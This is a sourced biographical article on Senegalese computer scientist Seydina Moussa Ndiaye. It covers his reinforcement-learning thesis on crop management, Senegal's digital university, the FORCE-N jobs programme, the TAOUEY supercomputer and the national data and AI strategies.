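# Seydina Moussa Ndiaye: Senegalese computer scientist, digital university leader and UN adviser on AI

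## Training and research in France: machine learning for farm decisions

Seydina Moussa Ndiaye is a Senegalese computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and related public policy. He directs a research group at Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University, Senegal's public distance-learning university, and is president of the Senegalese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a body of researchers and professionals. Readers outside Senegal are most likely to know him through the United Nations, whose Secretary-General chose him in 2023 for an advisory body on the international governance of AI. He began his career in Toulouse in the 1990s, researching how computers can learn to make good farming decisions over a growing season.

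### Degrees

Ndiaye holds a doctorate in computer science, specialising in AI, from Paul Sabatier University in Toulouse. Two of his hosts describe the degree this way: the digital education conference eLearning Africa, in *Seydina Ndiaye* (undated speaker biography), and Fudan University in China, in *Seydina Moussa Ndiaye* (2026). His thesis, dated February 1999, is titled *Apprentissage par renforcement en horizon fini* ("Reinforcement learning in finite horizon"), and its subtitle refers to an application to crop management rules.

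He also has an MBA. eLearning Africa says it is from "Paris Sorbonne University", while Fudan University says it is from IAE Paris-Sorbonne, a business school. These are probably the same degree, and the business school is more likely to have awarded it. Neither source gives a date for the MBA or mentions an earlier degree or a thesis supervisor. Frédérick Garcia, a researcher at the French agricultural research institute INRA, wrote three conference papers with Ndiaye in the year before the thesis, so he may have been the supervisor, but this is a guess.

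### A season as a chain of decisions

The three papers date from 1998. In January, Ndiaye and Garcia presented *Méthodes d'apprentissage pour la conduite de culture*, on learning methods for crop management, in Clermont-Ferrand. A more mathematical paper followed in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Madison. The archive of INRAE, INRA's successor, lists it under Garcia and Ndiayne, misspelling Ndiaye's name. In September, the pair presented *A simulation-based learning tool to design crop management strategies* in Aachen.

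A farmer who grows wheat or oilseed rape has to choose when to sow, how much nitrogen to spread and when, and whether to spray. These choices interact, since sowing early changes how much nitrogen the plants can use later, and the weather affects the crop between one choice and the next. *Apprentissage par renforcement pour l'optimisation de la conduite de culture du colza* (2014), a later paper by Trépos, Lemarié and colleagues at INRA, described how researchers had usually approached the problem. Agronomists wrote several plans from their own expertise, sometimes with rules for adapting to the state of the crop, and compared them in a computer model of the plant. They could therefore rank only the plans they had already thought of. Agricultural economists searched for the best decision, but mostly considered one decision at a time, such as the pest density at which spraying becomes profitable.

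Garcia and Ndiaye treated the season as a Markov decision process. At each stage the system is in a state s, which for a field could be the water and nitrogen in the soil and the mass of the plants. The farmer takes a decision d, and the system moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, d). The farmer then receives a reward r, the money earned less the money spent. The model assumes that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the decision. A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to every state, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward.

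Much of the theory concerns processes that never end, but a crop season has a finite horizon, meaning that the number of decisions N is known in advance. The farmer wants the largest expected total r₁ + … + r_N. The best decision for a given soil moisture may differ between October and February, so the policy needs a separate rule for each stage.

With all the transition probabilities in hand, one could solve the problem exactly by dynamic programming. The calculation starts at the harvest, after which there is nothing left to earn, and works backwards. If Vᵢ(s) is the most that one can expect to earn from stage i onwards, starting in state s, then

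Vᵢ(s) = max over d of Σ p(s′ | s, d) × [r(s, d, s′) + Vᵢ₊₁(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states and the value after the last stage is zero. The best decision at each stage is the one that reaches the maximum.

Nobody can write down these probabilities for a real crop, such as the chance that a given field in October turns into a given field in February, because a realistic crop model tracks many continuous quantities day by day. But one can run the model with a state, a decision and some weather, and observe the result. That is enough for reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns over many trials which decisions to take from the rewards that follow them.

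The best-known of these methods is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The program keeps a number Q(s, d) for each pair of state and decision, its current estimate of the total still to come if one takes d now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. In a finite season it keeps one such set of numbers per stage. After each simulated step it corrects the estimate it has just used. Trépos and colleagues write the correction as

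Qᵢ(s, d) ← Qᵢ(s, d) + α × [r + max Qᵢ₊₁(s′, d′) − Qᵢ(s, d)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the best estimate available at the next stage, minus the old estimate. The step size α, which shrinks as learning goes on, sets how much of the error the program corrects in each update. The program also has to try decisions that look poor, because its estimates of them might be wrong. A common method, called ε-greedy, is to take a random decision with a small probability ε and otherwise take the decision with the highest estimate (the "greedy" decision). The estimates converge on the true values as long as the program keeps trying every pair.

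### Q_H-learning and R_H-learning

R-learning, which Anton Schwartz proposed in 1993, was an alternative to Q-learning. It is designed to maximize the average reward per step, whereas Q-learning maximizes a total in which later rewards count for less. R-learning lacked the convergence proofs that had helped make Q-learning popular, but it often seemed to learn faster in experiments. Both methods were designed for an infinite horizon. In *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon*, Garcia and Ndiaye (1998) adapted them to a fixed number of decisions, named the results Q_H-learning and R_H-learning, and asked which learns faster and why.

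They could compare the two because, when every season has the same number of decisions, N, the policy with the highest total also has the highest average, which is the total divided by N. An algorithm built for averages can therefore solve the farmer's problem.

R_H-learning keeps two kinds of estimate. One is ρ, the average reward per stage. The other is a relative value R for each stage, state and decision, which measures how much better or worse than average the rest of the season should go. In the restatement by Trépos and colleagues, each simulated step first gives an error

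e = r − ρ + max R(next) − R(current)

and the program then raises R(current) by α × e. If the decision was the greedy one, it also raises ρ by β × e, where β is a second and usually smaller step size. After a random, exploratory decision it leaves ρ alone, since a poor result would then say little about what the policy itself can earn.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the reward r is 2, the current average ρ is 1, the best relative value at the next stage is 3 and the current relative value is 2.5. The error is 2 − 1 + 3 − 2.5 = 1.5. With α = 0.5, the relative value rises from 2.5 to 3.25. If the decision was greedy and β = 0.1, the average rises from 1 to 1.15.

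The last stage has no next stage, so the error there should be r − ρ − R(current). The 2014 paper prints a plus sign before R instead of a minus, and anyone who programs the algorithm from that page should correct it. If r − ρ is 1, α is 0.5 and the current estimate is 2, which is too high, the minus sign lowers the estimate to 1.5, closer to the right value, while the plus sign raises it to 3.5, and further updates would keep raising it. The profits in the paper are hardly consistent with estimates that keep growing, so the mistake is presumably in the printed formula and not in the program.

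Garcia and Ndiaye found that R_H-learning is faster than Q_H-learning. They used the ordinary differential equation method, which replaces a long run of small, noisy corrections with the smooth curve they follow on average. The shape of that curve near the solution can be used to work out what kind of step size makes the estimates converge fastest. In general the ideal step size is a matrix, so that an error observed in one place corrects many estimates at once, but Q_H-learning uses a single number and corrects only the pair it has just visited. R_H-learning is equivalent to Q_H-learning with a matrix of step sizes very close to the ideal one. R_H-learning was also faster in their experiments.

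The expected total for a pair is its relative value plus ρ for every decision still to be taken, including the present one. In the example above, a single observed step raises ρ by 0.15, so the implied total rises by 0.45 for every pair with three decisions left, by 0.30 for every pair with two left and by 0.15 at the last stage. Updating all the totals at once saves many trials early in learning, when the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. It does not affect which decision is chosen, because the totals for all the decisions available at a given stage change by the same amount.

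The result explained a pattern that people had seen in experiments but could not account for, which is a solid contribution for a doctoral student. It is a narrow result about speed, though. The analysis describes behaviour close to the solution and leaves open how the two methods compare when the program cannot store a separate number for every state, as in any realistic crop model. Finite horizons also remained a minority interest. *Finite Horizon Q-learning* (2021), which includes an application to smart electricity grids, fully proves that Q-learning of this kind is stable and converges, and notes that most work in the field had still gone into infinite-horizon problems.

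### The oilseed rape study

The fullest published test of R_H-learning on a crop came sixteen years after the Madison paper. Ndiaye was not involved, but Garcia was the last of the six authors. Trépos and colleagues coupled the algorithm to a simulation of oilseed rape that tracks growth, soil water, nitrogen and weeds, and used it to make four choices.

| Decision | When the program chooses | Options |
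|---|---|---|
| Sowing date | 30 July | 1 August, 1 September or 15 September |
| Autumn nitrogen | 25 days after the plants emerge | 40 or 100 units |
| Herbicide | 30 days after the plants emerge | None, or one treatment |
| Spring nitrogen | 13 February | Six schedules, which differ in amount and dates |

That makes 72 possible fixed plans. Before each decision the program received a few measurements, including the nitrogen in the soil and, from the autumn on, the dry matter the plants had produced. Since these vary continuously, the researchers laid several overlapping grids over them and learned one weight per grid cell instead of storing a value for every state. What the program learned in one state therefore carried over to similar ones.

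Weather was the only random element in the simulation. Each simulated season randomly drew one of 41 series of daily records from the stations at Versailles and Grignon, west of Paris, covering 1971 to 2008. Learning took 500,000 simulated seasons, or about three days on one processor.

As a baseline, the researchers first ran every fixed plan through every weather series. The plan with the highest average earnings, 416 euros, was to sow on 1 September, use the smaller nitrogen dose in autumn, skip the herbicide and spread 40 units on 1 March. It came first in 11 of the 41 series, while the same plan with sowing on 1 August came first in 13. A farmer who knew the weather in advance and picked the best plan for each series would have averaged 492 euros, so adapting to the weather could add at most 76 euros on average.

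The learned policy averaged 484 euros, 68 euros (about 16%) more than the best fixed plan and close to the 492 euros possible with perfect foresight. The paper gives the improvement from adapting as 18%, but that figure matches the gain with perfect foresight (76 euros on 416), not the learned policy's gain.

Even the 16% is doubtful, because the team tested the policy on the same 41 weather series used to train it. Over 500,000 seasons, the program saw each series roughly 12,000 times. With so few distinct years, autumn readings of soil water and nitrogen may be enough to identify the year, and the program could then know the spring weather in advance, which a farmer cannot. The team itself considered the risk of overfitting (learning the sample instead of the general pattern) too great. They planned to replace the records with a weather generator, a program that produces an almost unlimited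 supply of artificial years with the same statistics, and expected this to make learning harder.

Other limits come from the crop model. The team had wanted to include treatment against phoma, a fungal disease of oilseed rape, but dropped it because a fault in the model left the treatment with no effect on yield. The policy favours little nitrogen in spring and no herbicide, probably because the starting conditions were a deep soil with leftover nitrogen and few weeds. The team expects other choices on poorer or weedier land.

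Trépos and colleagues showed that R_H-learning can cope with a realistic crop model. They did not run Q_H-learning for comparison, so they did not test whether the speed advantage found in 1998 holds for such a model. They cited two close predecessors, a 1999 study by Garcia on nitrogen for wheat and a 2001 study, which he co-wrote, on irrigating maize. They knew of no one who had since planned a whole crop season in this way, which suggests that mostly Garcia and his colleagues had used the method.

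### Laboratories and start-ups

Ndiaye moved away from agricultural research. eLearning Africa credits him with more than ten years in AI laboratories and start-ups in Toulouse, Bordeaux and Paris, but names none of them. INRA is the only laboratory his publications connect him to, through the papers with Garcia, and it is uncertain whether he was an employee there or a hosted doctoral student. The available sources don't identify the start-ups, their products or his job titles.

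The dates are also imprecise. The same biography mentions ten years at Gaston Berger University in Senegal, then a post at the country's public distance-learning university, which he helped set up and which dates from 2013. If his ten years in France began with the thesis, they would have ended in 2009, and ten more at Gaston Berger would have ended in 2019. Either the French decade includes his doctoral years, which seems the simplest reading, or some of these periods overlap.

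## Building Senegal's digital university

### Saint-Louis

According to eLearning Africa, Ndiaye worked for ten years after his time in France at Gaston Berger University in Saint-Louis, on Senegal's northern coast. He gave the university's faculty of applied science and technology as his affiliation in a 2016 journal article. In July 2019, reviewers visiting the Université Virtuelle du Sénégal (UVS), the state's new distance-learning university, listed a Seydina M. Ndiaye among the people they met from its central management. If he moved to the UVS between those dates, his ten years in Saint-Louis began between about 2006 and 2009. His rank at Gaston Berger is unknown.

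*Ontologies-Based Platform for Sociocultural Knowledge Management* (Diallo, Corby and colleagues, 2016) described an online encyclopedia in which Senegalese communities would record their own places, events and history. The team complained that young Africans often know the geography of the West better than that of their own countries. For a computer to answer questions about such material, somebody has to write an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject and the ways they can relate. The five main kinds in the team's ontology were communities, localities, infrastructure, events and historical facts. For example, a community organises an event, which occurs in a piece of infrastructure. A second ontology dealt with time, because ordinary date formats cannot express "every Monday", "last year" or a season that depends on where one lives.

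Ndiaye was the last of the five authors. He had presented a first study of the subject in 2011 with two of the others, Papa Fary Diallo and Moussa Lo. Lo later headed the UVS.

Ndiaye also had software businesses. eLearning Africa, in a text probably from 2023, says he had been an entrepreneur for more than ten years, so he would have started by about 2013, while he was still at Gaston Berger. His products used AI, blockchain (shared records that are hard to alter) and networked devices for health, agriculture, transport, insurance and regional development. eLearning Africa names no company, product or customer, so it is unclear how large these businesses were or whether the agricultural work drew on his thesis.

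### A university without lecture halls

Senegal created the Université Virtuelle du Sénégal (UVS) because its universities were running out of room. In *L'Université Virtuelle du Sénégal (UVS)*, Coulibaly (2016) used official documents, research and press reports to show that more pupils were passing the baccalaureate, the exam that opens the way to university, but there were few institutions to take them. Rural regions had hardly any, and only 33% of students were women. Online teaching was meant to add places without adding campuses. AFD (2024), the French development agency, argues that it also spares rural students an expensive move and lowers the cost of each additional student. Coulibaly, who taught at Gaston Berger, thought the government also had a political motive, to absorb school leavers and prevent unrest.

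*UVS, UN-CHK*, a history by one of the digital university's first teachers (Dia, 2025), traces the idea to Saint-Louis, first to practical classes that Gaston Berger University taught remotely in the early 2000s and then to its institute for open and distance learning. Dia presents Mary Teuw Niane, the minister of higher education when the UVS opened, as its founding father. Dia's praise needs some discounting because the digital university helped pay for the book and Niane wrote the preface, but the book also gives a chapter to the student protests and disputes with the unions.

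A presidential decree created the UVS on 23 September 2013. Ndiaye helped set it up as a member of the steering committee, according to eLearning Africa, which does not describe what he did. He may have joined the committee because he worked at Gaston Berger, where the early experiments took place. He later joined the UVS as a teacher and researcher, and the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, lists him as a senior lecturer.

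A teacher supplies the content for a UVS course, and technical staff fit it to a standard template, add videos and put it on an online platform. Students work through it mostly on their own, can post questions in a forum, and have a weekly online session with a tutor. The university gives each student a laptop and a mobile internet key. It also runs open digital spaces (ENOs), local centres with classrooms, computers and internet access, where students sit exams and can meet each other. It had 13 of these centres in 2019 and 18 in 2024, and plans to have 50, with at least one in every department of the country.

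Teaching began in January 2014, several months late, and opened with courses in leadership and personal development. The head of the university wanted students to learn responsibility first, then the online platform, then their subject. He promised to finish that academic year by March 2015. In July 2015 a student told *Le Monde* that her class had still not completed a year. The first students graduated in March 2018, more than four years after starting a three-year degree.

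Coulibaly reports that the lecturers' union leader in Dakar called the project a failure. Other academics objected that distance learning suits people who already know how to study. Their caution had a precedent. For twenty years, the Agence universitaire de la Francophonie, a network of French-speaking universities, had offered online degrees in Senegal only to students in their third year or above. The head of the UVS answered in 2016 that 61% of first-year students passed. Coulibaly does not report whether that figure includes students who had stopped attending, and if it does not, it is a weak defence. A later answer was that the university had survived. SenePlus' *L'année académique 2023-2024 ne souffrira d'aucune perturbation* describes a speaker at the tenth anniversary of one of the centres who read out an old article calling the students guinea pigs, and then celebrated the centre's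 ten years.

### Growth and a new name

In January 2023 the president renamed the UVS the Université numérique Cheikh Hamidou Kane (UN-CHK), after the novelist who wrote *L'Aventure ambiguë*. The *Revue de presse* (2023) of Cheikh Anta Diop University (UCAD) in Dakar carried the announcement. By then the UVS was one of the country's main universities. AFD reports that it took one in five new baccalaureate holders in 2022, and UN-CHK (2024) put its enrolment at more than 74,000. Most of the earlier figures come from the quality authority's external review, *Rapport de l'évaluation institutionnelle de l'Université virtuelle du Sénégal (UVS)*, by Sall, Aw and colleagues (2019).

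| Date | Students | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 2,090 | Sall and colleagues |
| February 2016 | More than 10,500 | Coulibaly |
| August 2018 | 19,137 | Sall and colleagues |
| 2018–19 | 29,000 | Sall and colleagues |
| November 2024 | More than 74,000 | UN-CHK |

Sall and colleagues report that the number of students grew by 915% up to August 2018, but it had grown to about nine times its original size, an increase of 816%.

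The university reached many of the people it was meant for. In 2018, 47% of its students were women, the highest share at any university in Senegal, and 56% of students lived in departments with no other public university.

### The external review

The UVS had asked for formal authorisation to award bachelor's and master's degrees, and the quality authority, ANAQ-Sup, sent six experts to examine it for three days in July 2019. They interviewed managers, teachers, tutors and students, tried the platform, visited centres in Dakar and Thiès, and spoke by video to students in other towns. In their report that November, Sall and colleagues judged that the UVS met 27 of 34 standards and recommended authorisation for 13 bachelor's and 13 master's degrees. They praised the videos, the computer systems and the young, motivated staff.

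Their most worrying figure was a first-year dropout rate of up to 45%, which they called a serious threat to the university's economic model. The UVS still passed the standard on student progress because it tracked its students, as the standard required, but it had not analysed why they left.

The university had 21 permanent teachers for 29,000 students, or one for roughly every 1,400. It also used 400 associate teachers and almost 1,600 tutors. About half of the tutors worked regularly, or one for around every 36 students. The reviewers accepted that the university could do its job this way but urged it to hire. Students wanted more tutors, and wanted some of the existing ones to stop arriving late or missing sessions. Money was also short. The 2019 budget was about 5 billion CFA francs, or some 172,000 francs (260 euros) per student.

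The UVS failed the standard on research, to which it gave less than 0.5% of its budget. Its permanent staff did their research through laboratories at other universities. However, the UVS had made research a priority in its plan for 2018 to 2022 and put someone in charge of organising it. It has since gained at least one research group of its own, which Ndiaye directs.

The reviewers most harshly criticised a partnership in which the UVS awarded degrees to students of a state programme for young entrepreneurs. A 2018 agreement gave the university a part in admissions, exams and marking, but no UVS teacher taught on the programme, and the university took no part in the exams and had never received the curriculum. Sall and colleagues thought the programme itself excellent, but they left its degrees off the list they recommended. They report no explanation from the university.

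### Who logs in

Mada Lucienne Tendeng, a teaching adviser at Université Laval in Canada, studied the university's courses in her doctoral research on students who enrolled in 2019–20. *Usages et non-usages du numérique dans le modèle pédagogique* (Tendeng, 2023) draws on that research. She examined the traces that students and tutors had left on the platform in three first-semester courses, one from each of the university's divisions, and interviewed students, tutors and staff. She used Michael Moore's theory of transactional distance, the gap in understanding that can open between teacher and student. In this theory, the gap widens when a course is rigid and offers little dialogue, and students then need more independence to cope.

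Only about 20% of the students took part regularly, according to a rough estimate based on the platform's records and on staff, including a tutor who had never had more than 20 students take part from a group of about 100. Students can skip the sessions and still sit the exam, so this figure is not a dropout rate. Tendeng lists possible reasons, including lack of a computer, poor internet or electricity, a second course taken in person elsewhere, and loss of interest, but does not measure how much each one matters.

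The forums were nearly empty, and one student admitted to not knowing how to use them. Tutors often lectured, sometimes for two hours, in weekly sessions meant for questions. Students could reply only by typed chat because sound and video used too much data. Tendeng, who used to teach French in Senegalese secondary schools, suspects that having to write in formal French put many students off. The same students talked freely and set each other exercises in WhatsApp groups, and the keenest met at the open digital spaces, but the course designs made no use of either.

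Staff defended the model by pointing to the open digital spaces as their answer for students used to classrooms. They also thought regular face-to-face tutorials would cost too much, and one put the price at about 10 million CFA francs (15,000 euros) over two years. Tendeng presents this as the price for a whole cohort. If so, it is about 0.1% of the 2019 budget per year, which is too little to justify not offering them, but the staff member may have meant a single course. Tendeng also found the courses too rigid, but the students she interviewed felt they had too much freedom.

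Her evidence comes from beginners on three courses, so it may not apply to master's students or to later years. Some of the practical problems have lasted, though. SenePlus' *L'Université virtuelle du Sénégal cherche des repères* reported recurring connection problems more than ten years after the university's creation, and added that the new authorities were working on them. Mansaly's *Université numérique* reported that in June 2026, students in Ziguinchor who had gained their places in July 2025 complained of going almost 11 months without courses because they had no equipment.

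### FORCE-N

Ndiaye's most prominent post at the university was director of FORCE-N, a programme to train young people for digital work and help them find or create jobs. The Mastercard Foundation, which funds the programme, describes three components in *FORCE-N*. The first offers short certificate courses designed with people from the industry. The second connects job seekers with employers and helps small businesses with finance and training. The third supports science, technology and mathematics in secondary schools.

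Sources give different end dates for FORCE-N. The foundation lists it as running from 2021 to 2027, which fits FORCE-N's description of itself as a six-year programme launched in November 2021. Elsewhere, FORCE-N advertises five years, from 2022 to 2026. The organisers may have counted from the agreement in one case and from the first activities in the other, but nobody has explained the difference.

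Sources also differ on the target. eLearning Africa gives it as 70,000 digital jobs by 2027. Njoya (2025), in *Senegal's Force-N Program Launches Steering Committee to Boost Digital Jobs*, also gives 70,000 jobs, along with 10,000 entrepreneurs and 1,000 start-ups. Wolfenden (2025), in *Senegal Launches FORCE-N Program to Train 80,000 Youth in Digital Professions*, reports a plan to train 80,000 people and place 70,000 of them, or seven in eight, in paid work. Wolfenden also describes a July 2025 meeting as the programme's launch, but it was the first meeting of a new steering committee, and the programme was already about three years old.

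| Aim | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,000 people | 10,491 certified (Mastercard Foundation, undated) |
| Jobs | 70,000 | 13,554 people linked to job opportunities (Njoya, August 2025); 3,961 jobs created or improved (Mastercard Foundation, undated) |
| Entrepreneurs | 10,000 supported | 2,548 trained in entrepreneurship (Njoya, August 2025) |
| Start-ups | 1,000 | 7 (both sources) |

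The 13,554 figure counts people linked to opportunities, not jobs created, so it does not show that FORCE-N was a fifth of the way to 70,000. Linking someone to an opportunity may mean only introducing them to an employer, who can still hire somebody else. Even a successful placement does not necessarily create a job, because the employer might have filled the same post without the programme. The foundation's figure of 3,961 is closer to what the target describes, at about 6% of it, but it combines new jobs with existing ones that improved. The 2,548 figure covers only training in entrepreneurship.

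Some of the training went to people who already had jobs. In October 2025, TechAfrica News' *1,200 Delivery Drivers Trained in Dakar as Force-N Sénégal Advances Digital Skills* reported on a course meant to make delivery workers in the capital more professional and more comfortable with digital tools. The course may well have improved their jobs, but that is different from creating new ones in the digital sector.

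By August 2025 FORCE-N had used more than 60% of its time on either calendar. Njoya called the results modest, which was generous given that the programme had produced seven start-ups out of a planned thousand. There seem to be no public totals dated 2026, the year the programme ends on the shorter calendar.

Ndiaye was director of FORCE-N by about 2023, when eLearning Africa published his biography. He still held the post when the Centre on Regulation in Europe described him as a member of the UN advisory body, which dates from October 2023. Fudan University's July 2026 profile describes him as head of his research group and doesn't mention FORCE-N. He has probably stepped down, but no announcement confirms this and no successor has been named, so it is unclear how much of the record up to August 2025 dates from his time as director.

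### The ministry and the African Union

Alongside these posts, Ndiaye has advised the Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Innovation. eLearning Africa credits him with leading "the entire digital transformation of Senegalese higher education", and the Centre on Regulation in Europe also describes him as steering it. Both descriptions come from speaker or member biographies, and the only project they name is the purchase of the state's supercomputer, TAOUEY, which he coordinated. The universities had much to improve. In 2019, Sall and colleagues found that all the country's public universities shared a single connection of 310 megabits per second, about what one well-connected household can buy today.

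In an interview reproduced in SenePlus' *Enseignement en ligne, le cas UVS du Sénégal cité en exemple*, Ndiaye's former co-author Moussa Lo claimed that most African countries were taking ideas from the Senegalese model, and he named Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso. Lo was rector of UN-CHK until a decree of 26 December 2024 replaced him with Samuel Ouya (UN-CHK, 2025). The African Union engaged Ndiaye as an expert on Agenda 2063, its long-term development plan. According to eLearning Africa, his work there included helping to establish the Pan African Virtual and E-University, a continent-wide distance-learning project.

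## Advising Senegal and the African Union on AI

### TAOUEY

Senegal used French credit to buy TAOUEY, the supercomputer whose purchase Ndiaye coordinated, from the French computing company Atos. In December 2016, during President Macky Sall's state visit to France, two Senegalese ministers and the French public investment bank, Bpifrance, signed a 15-million-euro financing agreement. The French trade magazine Le Moci reported that in October 2017 Bpifrance signed a buyer credit, a loan that lets a foreign customer pay for a French product.

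In January 2019, Senegal's minister of higher education expected the TAOUEY supercomputer to be delivered within months, according to Ecofin Agency's *Atos to deliver Senegal's supercomputer in the coming months* (2019). It was to go to a national computing centre in Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar, and reach about 320 teraflops, or 320 trillion calculations per second. The planned uses were simulations of weather, water, crop growth and oil fields, and did not include AI. That speed was respectable for such work, but five of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, launched in 2022, have a similar peak speed in high-precision arithmetic. TAOUEY is therefore far too small to train a large language model of the kind behind today's chatbots.

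TAOUEY took years to put into operation. In November 2020, UVS researchers modelling the spread of COVID-19 used a different supercomputer, which Atos ran and offered to virus researchers worldwide (Atos, 2020). This is only weak evidence that TAOUEY was not ready, because the Atos machine had an unusually large shared memory that suited the model, and the chipmaker Intel helped to pay for it. The Government of Senegal's *Stratégie Nationale des Données du Sénégal*, the national data strategy for 2023 to 2028, is clearer evidence. It still listed making the supercomputer operational as a task for the ministry of higher education and CINERI, the public body that runs computing infrastructure for universities and research. Fondation Van Allen's *Visit of Moussa BALDE, Ph.D., Minister of Higher Education, Research and Innovation* (2022) names Ousmane Thiare as CINERI's director general.

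By May 2025, the French embassy and CINERI had a joint project, Go Taouey, to bring the supercomputer into service faster. Mathieu Bécue, the embassy's attaché for innovation, described it in *Le Sénégal trace sa voie vers un futur numérique avec l'IA* (2025), a special issue of the Senegalese technology magazine Socialnetlink. Selected university teams would run calculations on health and the environment, start-ups would test their services on the machine, and the project would advertise it to other researchers. An editorial in the same issue called for a supercomputer that works at all times. Bécue's account comes closest to answering that call, but it does not explain why a machine due in 2019 still needed help to enter service.

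*Governance, sovereign infrastructure and skills development* (2026), a paper Senegal submitted to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, provides a more recent sign that the TAOUEY supercomputer is being used. According to the paper, a laboratory at Cheikh Anta Diop University has developed SENEGAL-AI, a language-model service that relies on TAOUEY and can be shared by several organisations. This is plausible, because running a small, existing model takes much less computing power than training one. The abstract doesn't give the number of users or how much of the time the supercomputer is running.

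It is unclear how much of the delay concerns Ndiaye, because sources describe his job differently. eLearning Africa and the Centre on Regulation in Europe say he coordinated the acquisition. Fudan University adds "deployment", the stage where most of the trouble seems to have occurred. None of them gives dates for his role.

The government that took office in 2024 wants another supercomputer. SenePlus' *Le Sénégal signe un protocole d'accord avec Google* reports that the digital minister visited Nvidia's headquarters and presented plans there for a machine that would serve the wider region.

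### Seats on national bodies

Ndiaye's biographies list seats on six national bodies but give no appointment dates, so the table shows when each seat first appears. The eLearning Africa biography accompanies a May 2023 conference session, and the Centre on Regulation in Europe's dates from October 2023 or later.

| Body | What it does | Ndiaye's membership |
|---|---|---|
| National Digital Council | Advises the government on digital policy | Listed by about May 2023; over by July 2026 |
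| National Cryptology Commission | Oversees the supply and use of encryption | Listed in or after October 2023 |
| Steering committee of the Digital Technology Park | Supervises the building of a technology campus in Diamniadio | Listed by about May 2023 |
| Board of SENUM SA | Oversees the state company for digital infrastructure and online public services | Listed by about May 2023 |
| Monitoring committee of Senegal Digital 2025 | Follows the national digital plan for 2016 to 2025 | Listed by about May 2023 |
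| Task force on the national data strategy | Prepared the strategy | Listed by about May 2023 |

Ndiaye's Digital Council seat is the only one known to have ended. Fudan University's short profile of July 2026 describes it in the past tense but leaves out the other five bodies, so it does not show whether he still sits on any of them. The task force presumably ended when the data strategy was finished.

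The technology park, which was to include offices, a training centre and a data centre, was supposed to take five years from 2016. CCE Online News put its total cost at 73.62 million euros, with the African Development Bank paying 87%, and reported in December 2022 that the park was about 80% complete. Almost four years later, the bank judged it "unfinished and not operational", according to Seneweb's *Diamniadio : la BAD fâchée par le projet de Parc des technologies numériques* (2026). The four main building contracts were 86.4% complete, the training centre was about 55% complete, and nobody could confirm that any computer equipment had arrived for the data centre.

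The bank's report, dated 10 November 2026, mentions six extensions, poor contract management, cost overruns and several stoppages. It rates progress towards the project's aims as unsatisfactory but says the buildings could still be valuable if the state finishes and equips them. A steering committee shares responsibility for a project of this kind, but Seneweb's account does not mention the committee, and there is no evidence of what Ndiaye argued for as a member.

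SENUM SA also drew criticism. In a presentation of its digital policy, the Government of Senegal (2025) counted 970 administrative procedures and said that SENUM's outgoing managers had announced 34 of them as available online. The ministry found that citizens could not complete any of the 34 online from start to finish. The count excluded the tax office, customs and the national school of administration, which had their own systems. The criticism concerns SENUM's managers, not its board. A new government has an interest in making its predecessor look bad, but this claim is precise and outsiders could test it.

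### The data strategy and the AI strategy

The data strategy aims for data to drive growth, inclusion and innovation by 2028. Its 59 main measures cover law, infrastructure, uses and skills. The legal measures include a general law on data, an authority to enforce it, and an update of the 2008 law on personal data. The government also wanted rules on the data that large American technology companies hold about Senegalese citizens. For infrastructure, it planned a national cloud to store the state's data by default and a "data lake", a shared store for public data from different sectors.

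Some measures are better thought out than others. The agriculture section gives named agencies tasks, such as placing trained statisticians in the bodies that collect farm data, while several education measures specify little beyond a ministry. One legal measure was to write a national AI strategy, which suggests that the government drafted the data strategy at the same time as the AI strategy or slightly earlier.

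The communications ministry published the AI strategy in 2023. The fullest public summary is the OECD's entry *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026), which Senegal's contact point supplied. The strategy's four objectives are to support the economic development plan then in effect, improve living conditions, encourage solidarity in West Africa, and make AI trustworthy while protecting national sovereignty. The 52 actions under these objectives range from training to bringing research to market.

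According to the strategy, Senegal's researchers, entrepreneurs, investors and officials lacked a common framework, and most of the laws were over ten years old and gave more weight to protection than to innovation. AI could also widen the gap between towns and the countryside. In response, the government planned to create a research and training institute, a governance body and an ethics committee, and to fund research and start-ups. Companies could test products in regulatory sandboxes, where a regulator supervises trials under relaxed rules, and high-risk systems would need an impact assessment.

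The strategy's main target is to train about 90,000 people in data science and AI by 2028, from students to senior decision-makers. The programmes known so far are much smaller. Sen Hub IA, which the French embassy launched in May 2024 to support the strategy's first activities, plans to train more than 150 lecturers and nearly 200 graduates, together about 0.4% of the target. Universities and private schools also train people, but no total is available. A national AI cluster, a formal grouping of companies and researchers, was also due under the strategy by the end of 2025. The OECD entry, dated April 2026, still describes the cluster as a plan. It gives no budget and reports that nobody has evaluated the strategy.

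Ndiaye's part in these documents is hard to measure. The Centre on Regulation in Europe says he supported the government in conceiving both strategies, and Fudan University calls his support "pivotal". His seat on the data strategy's task force makes the general claim credible for that strategy. No comparable post is on record for the AI strategy, and he was certainly not the only adviser. Paris Peace Forum's *Stratégie Nationale IA du Sénégal* (2025) describes support from Expertise France, the French technical cooperation agency, in drafting the strategy and carrying it out. No source attributes a particular measure to Ndiaye.

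### After the change of government

Bassirou Diomaye Faye became president in April 2024 and launched his own digital strategy, the *New Deal Technologique* (Government of Senegal, 2025), in February 2025. It puts digital sovereignty first, followed by online public services. The government wants 100,000 graduates in digital subjects and all sensitive data stored inside the country by 2034. It presents AI as central to these plans, but its February presentation lists the AI strategy among the previous government's initiatives. The AI strategy's first objective was to serve Macky Sall's development plan, which Faye had replaced. In May 2025, a Socialnetlink editorial called for the AI strategy to be revised to fit the New Deal.

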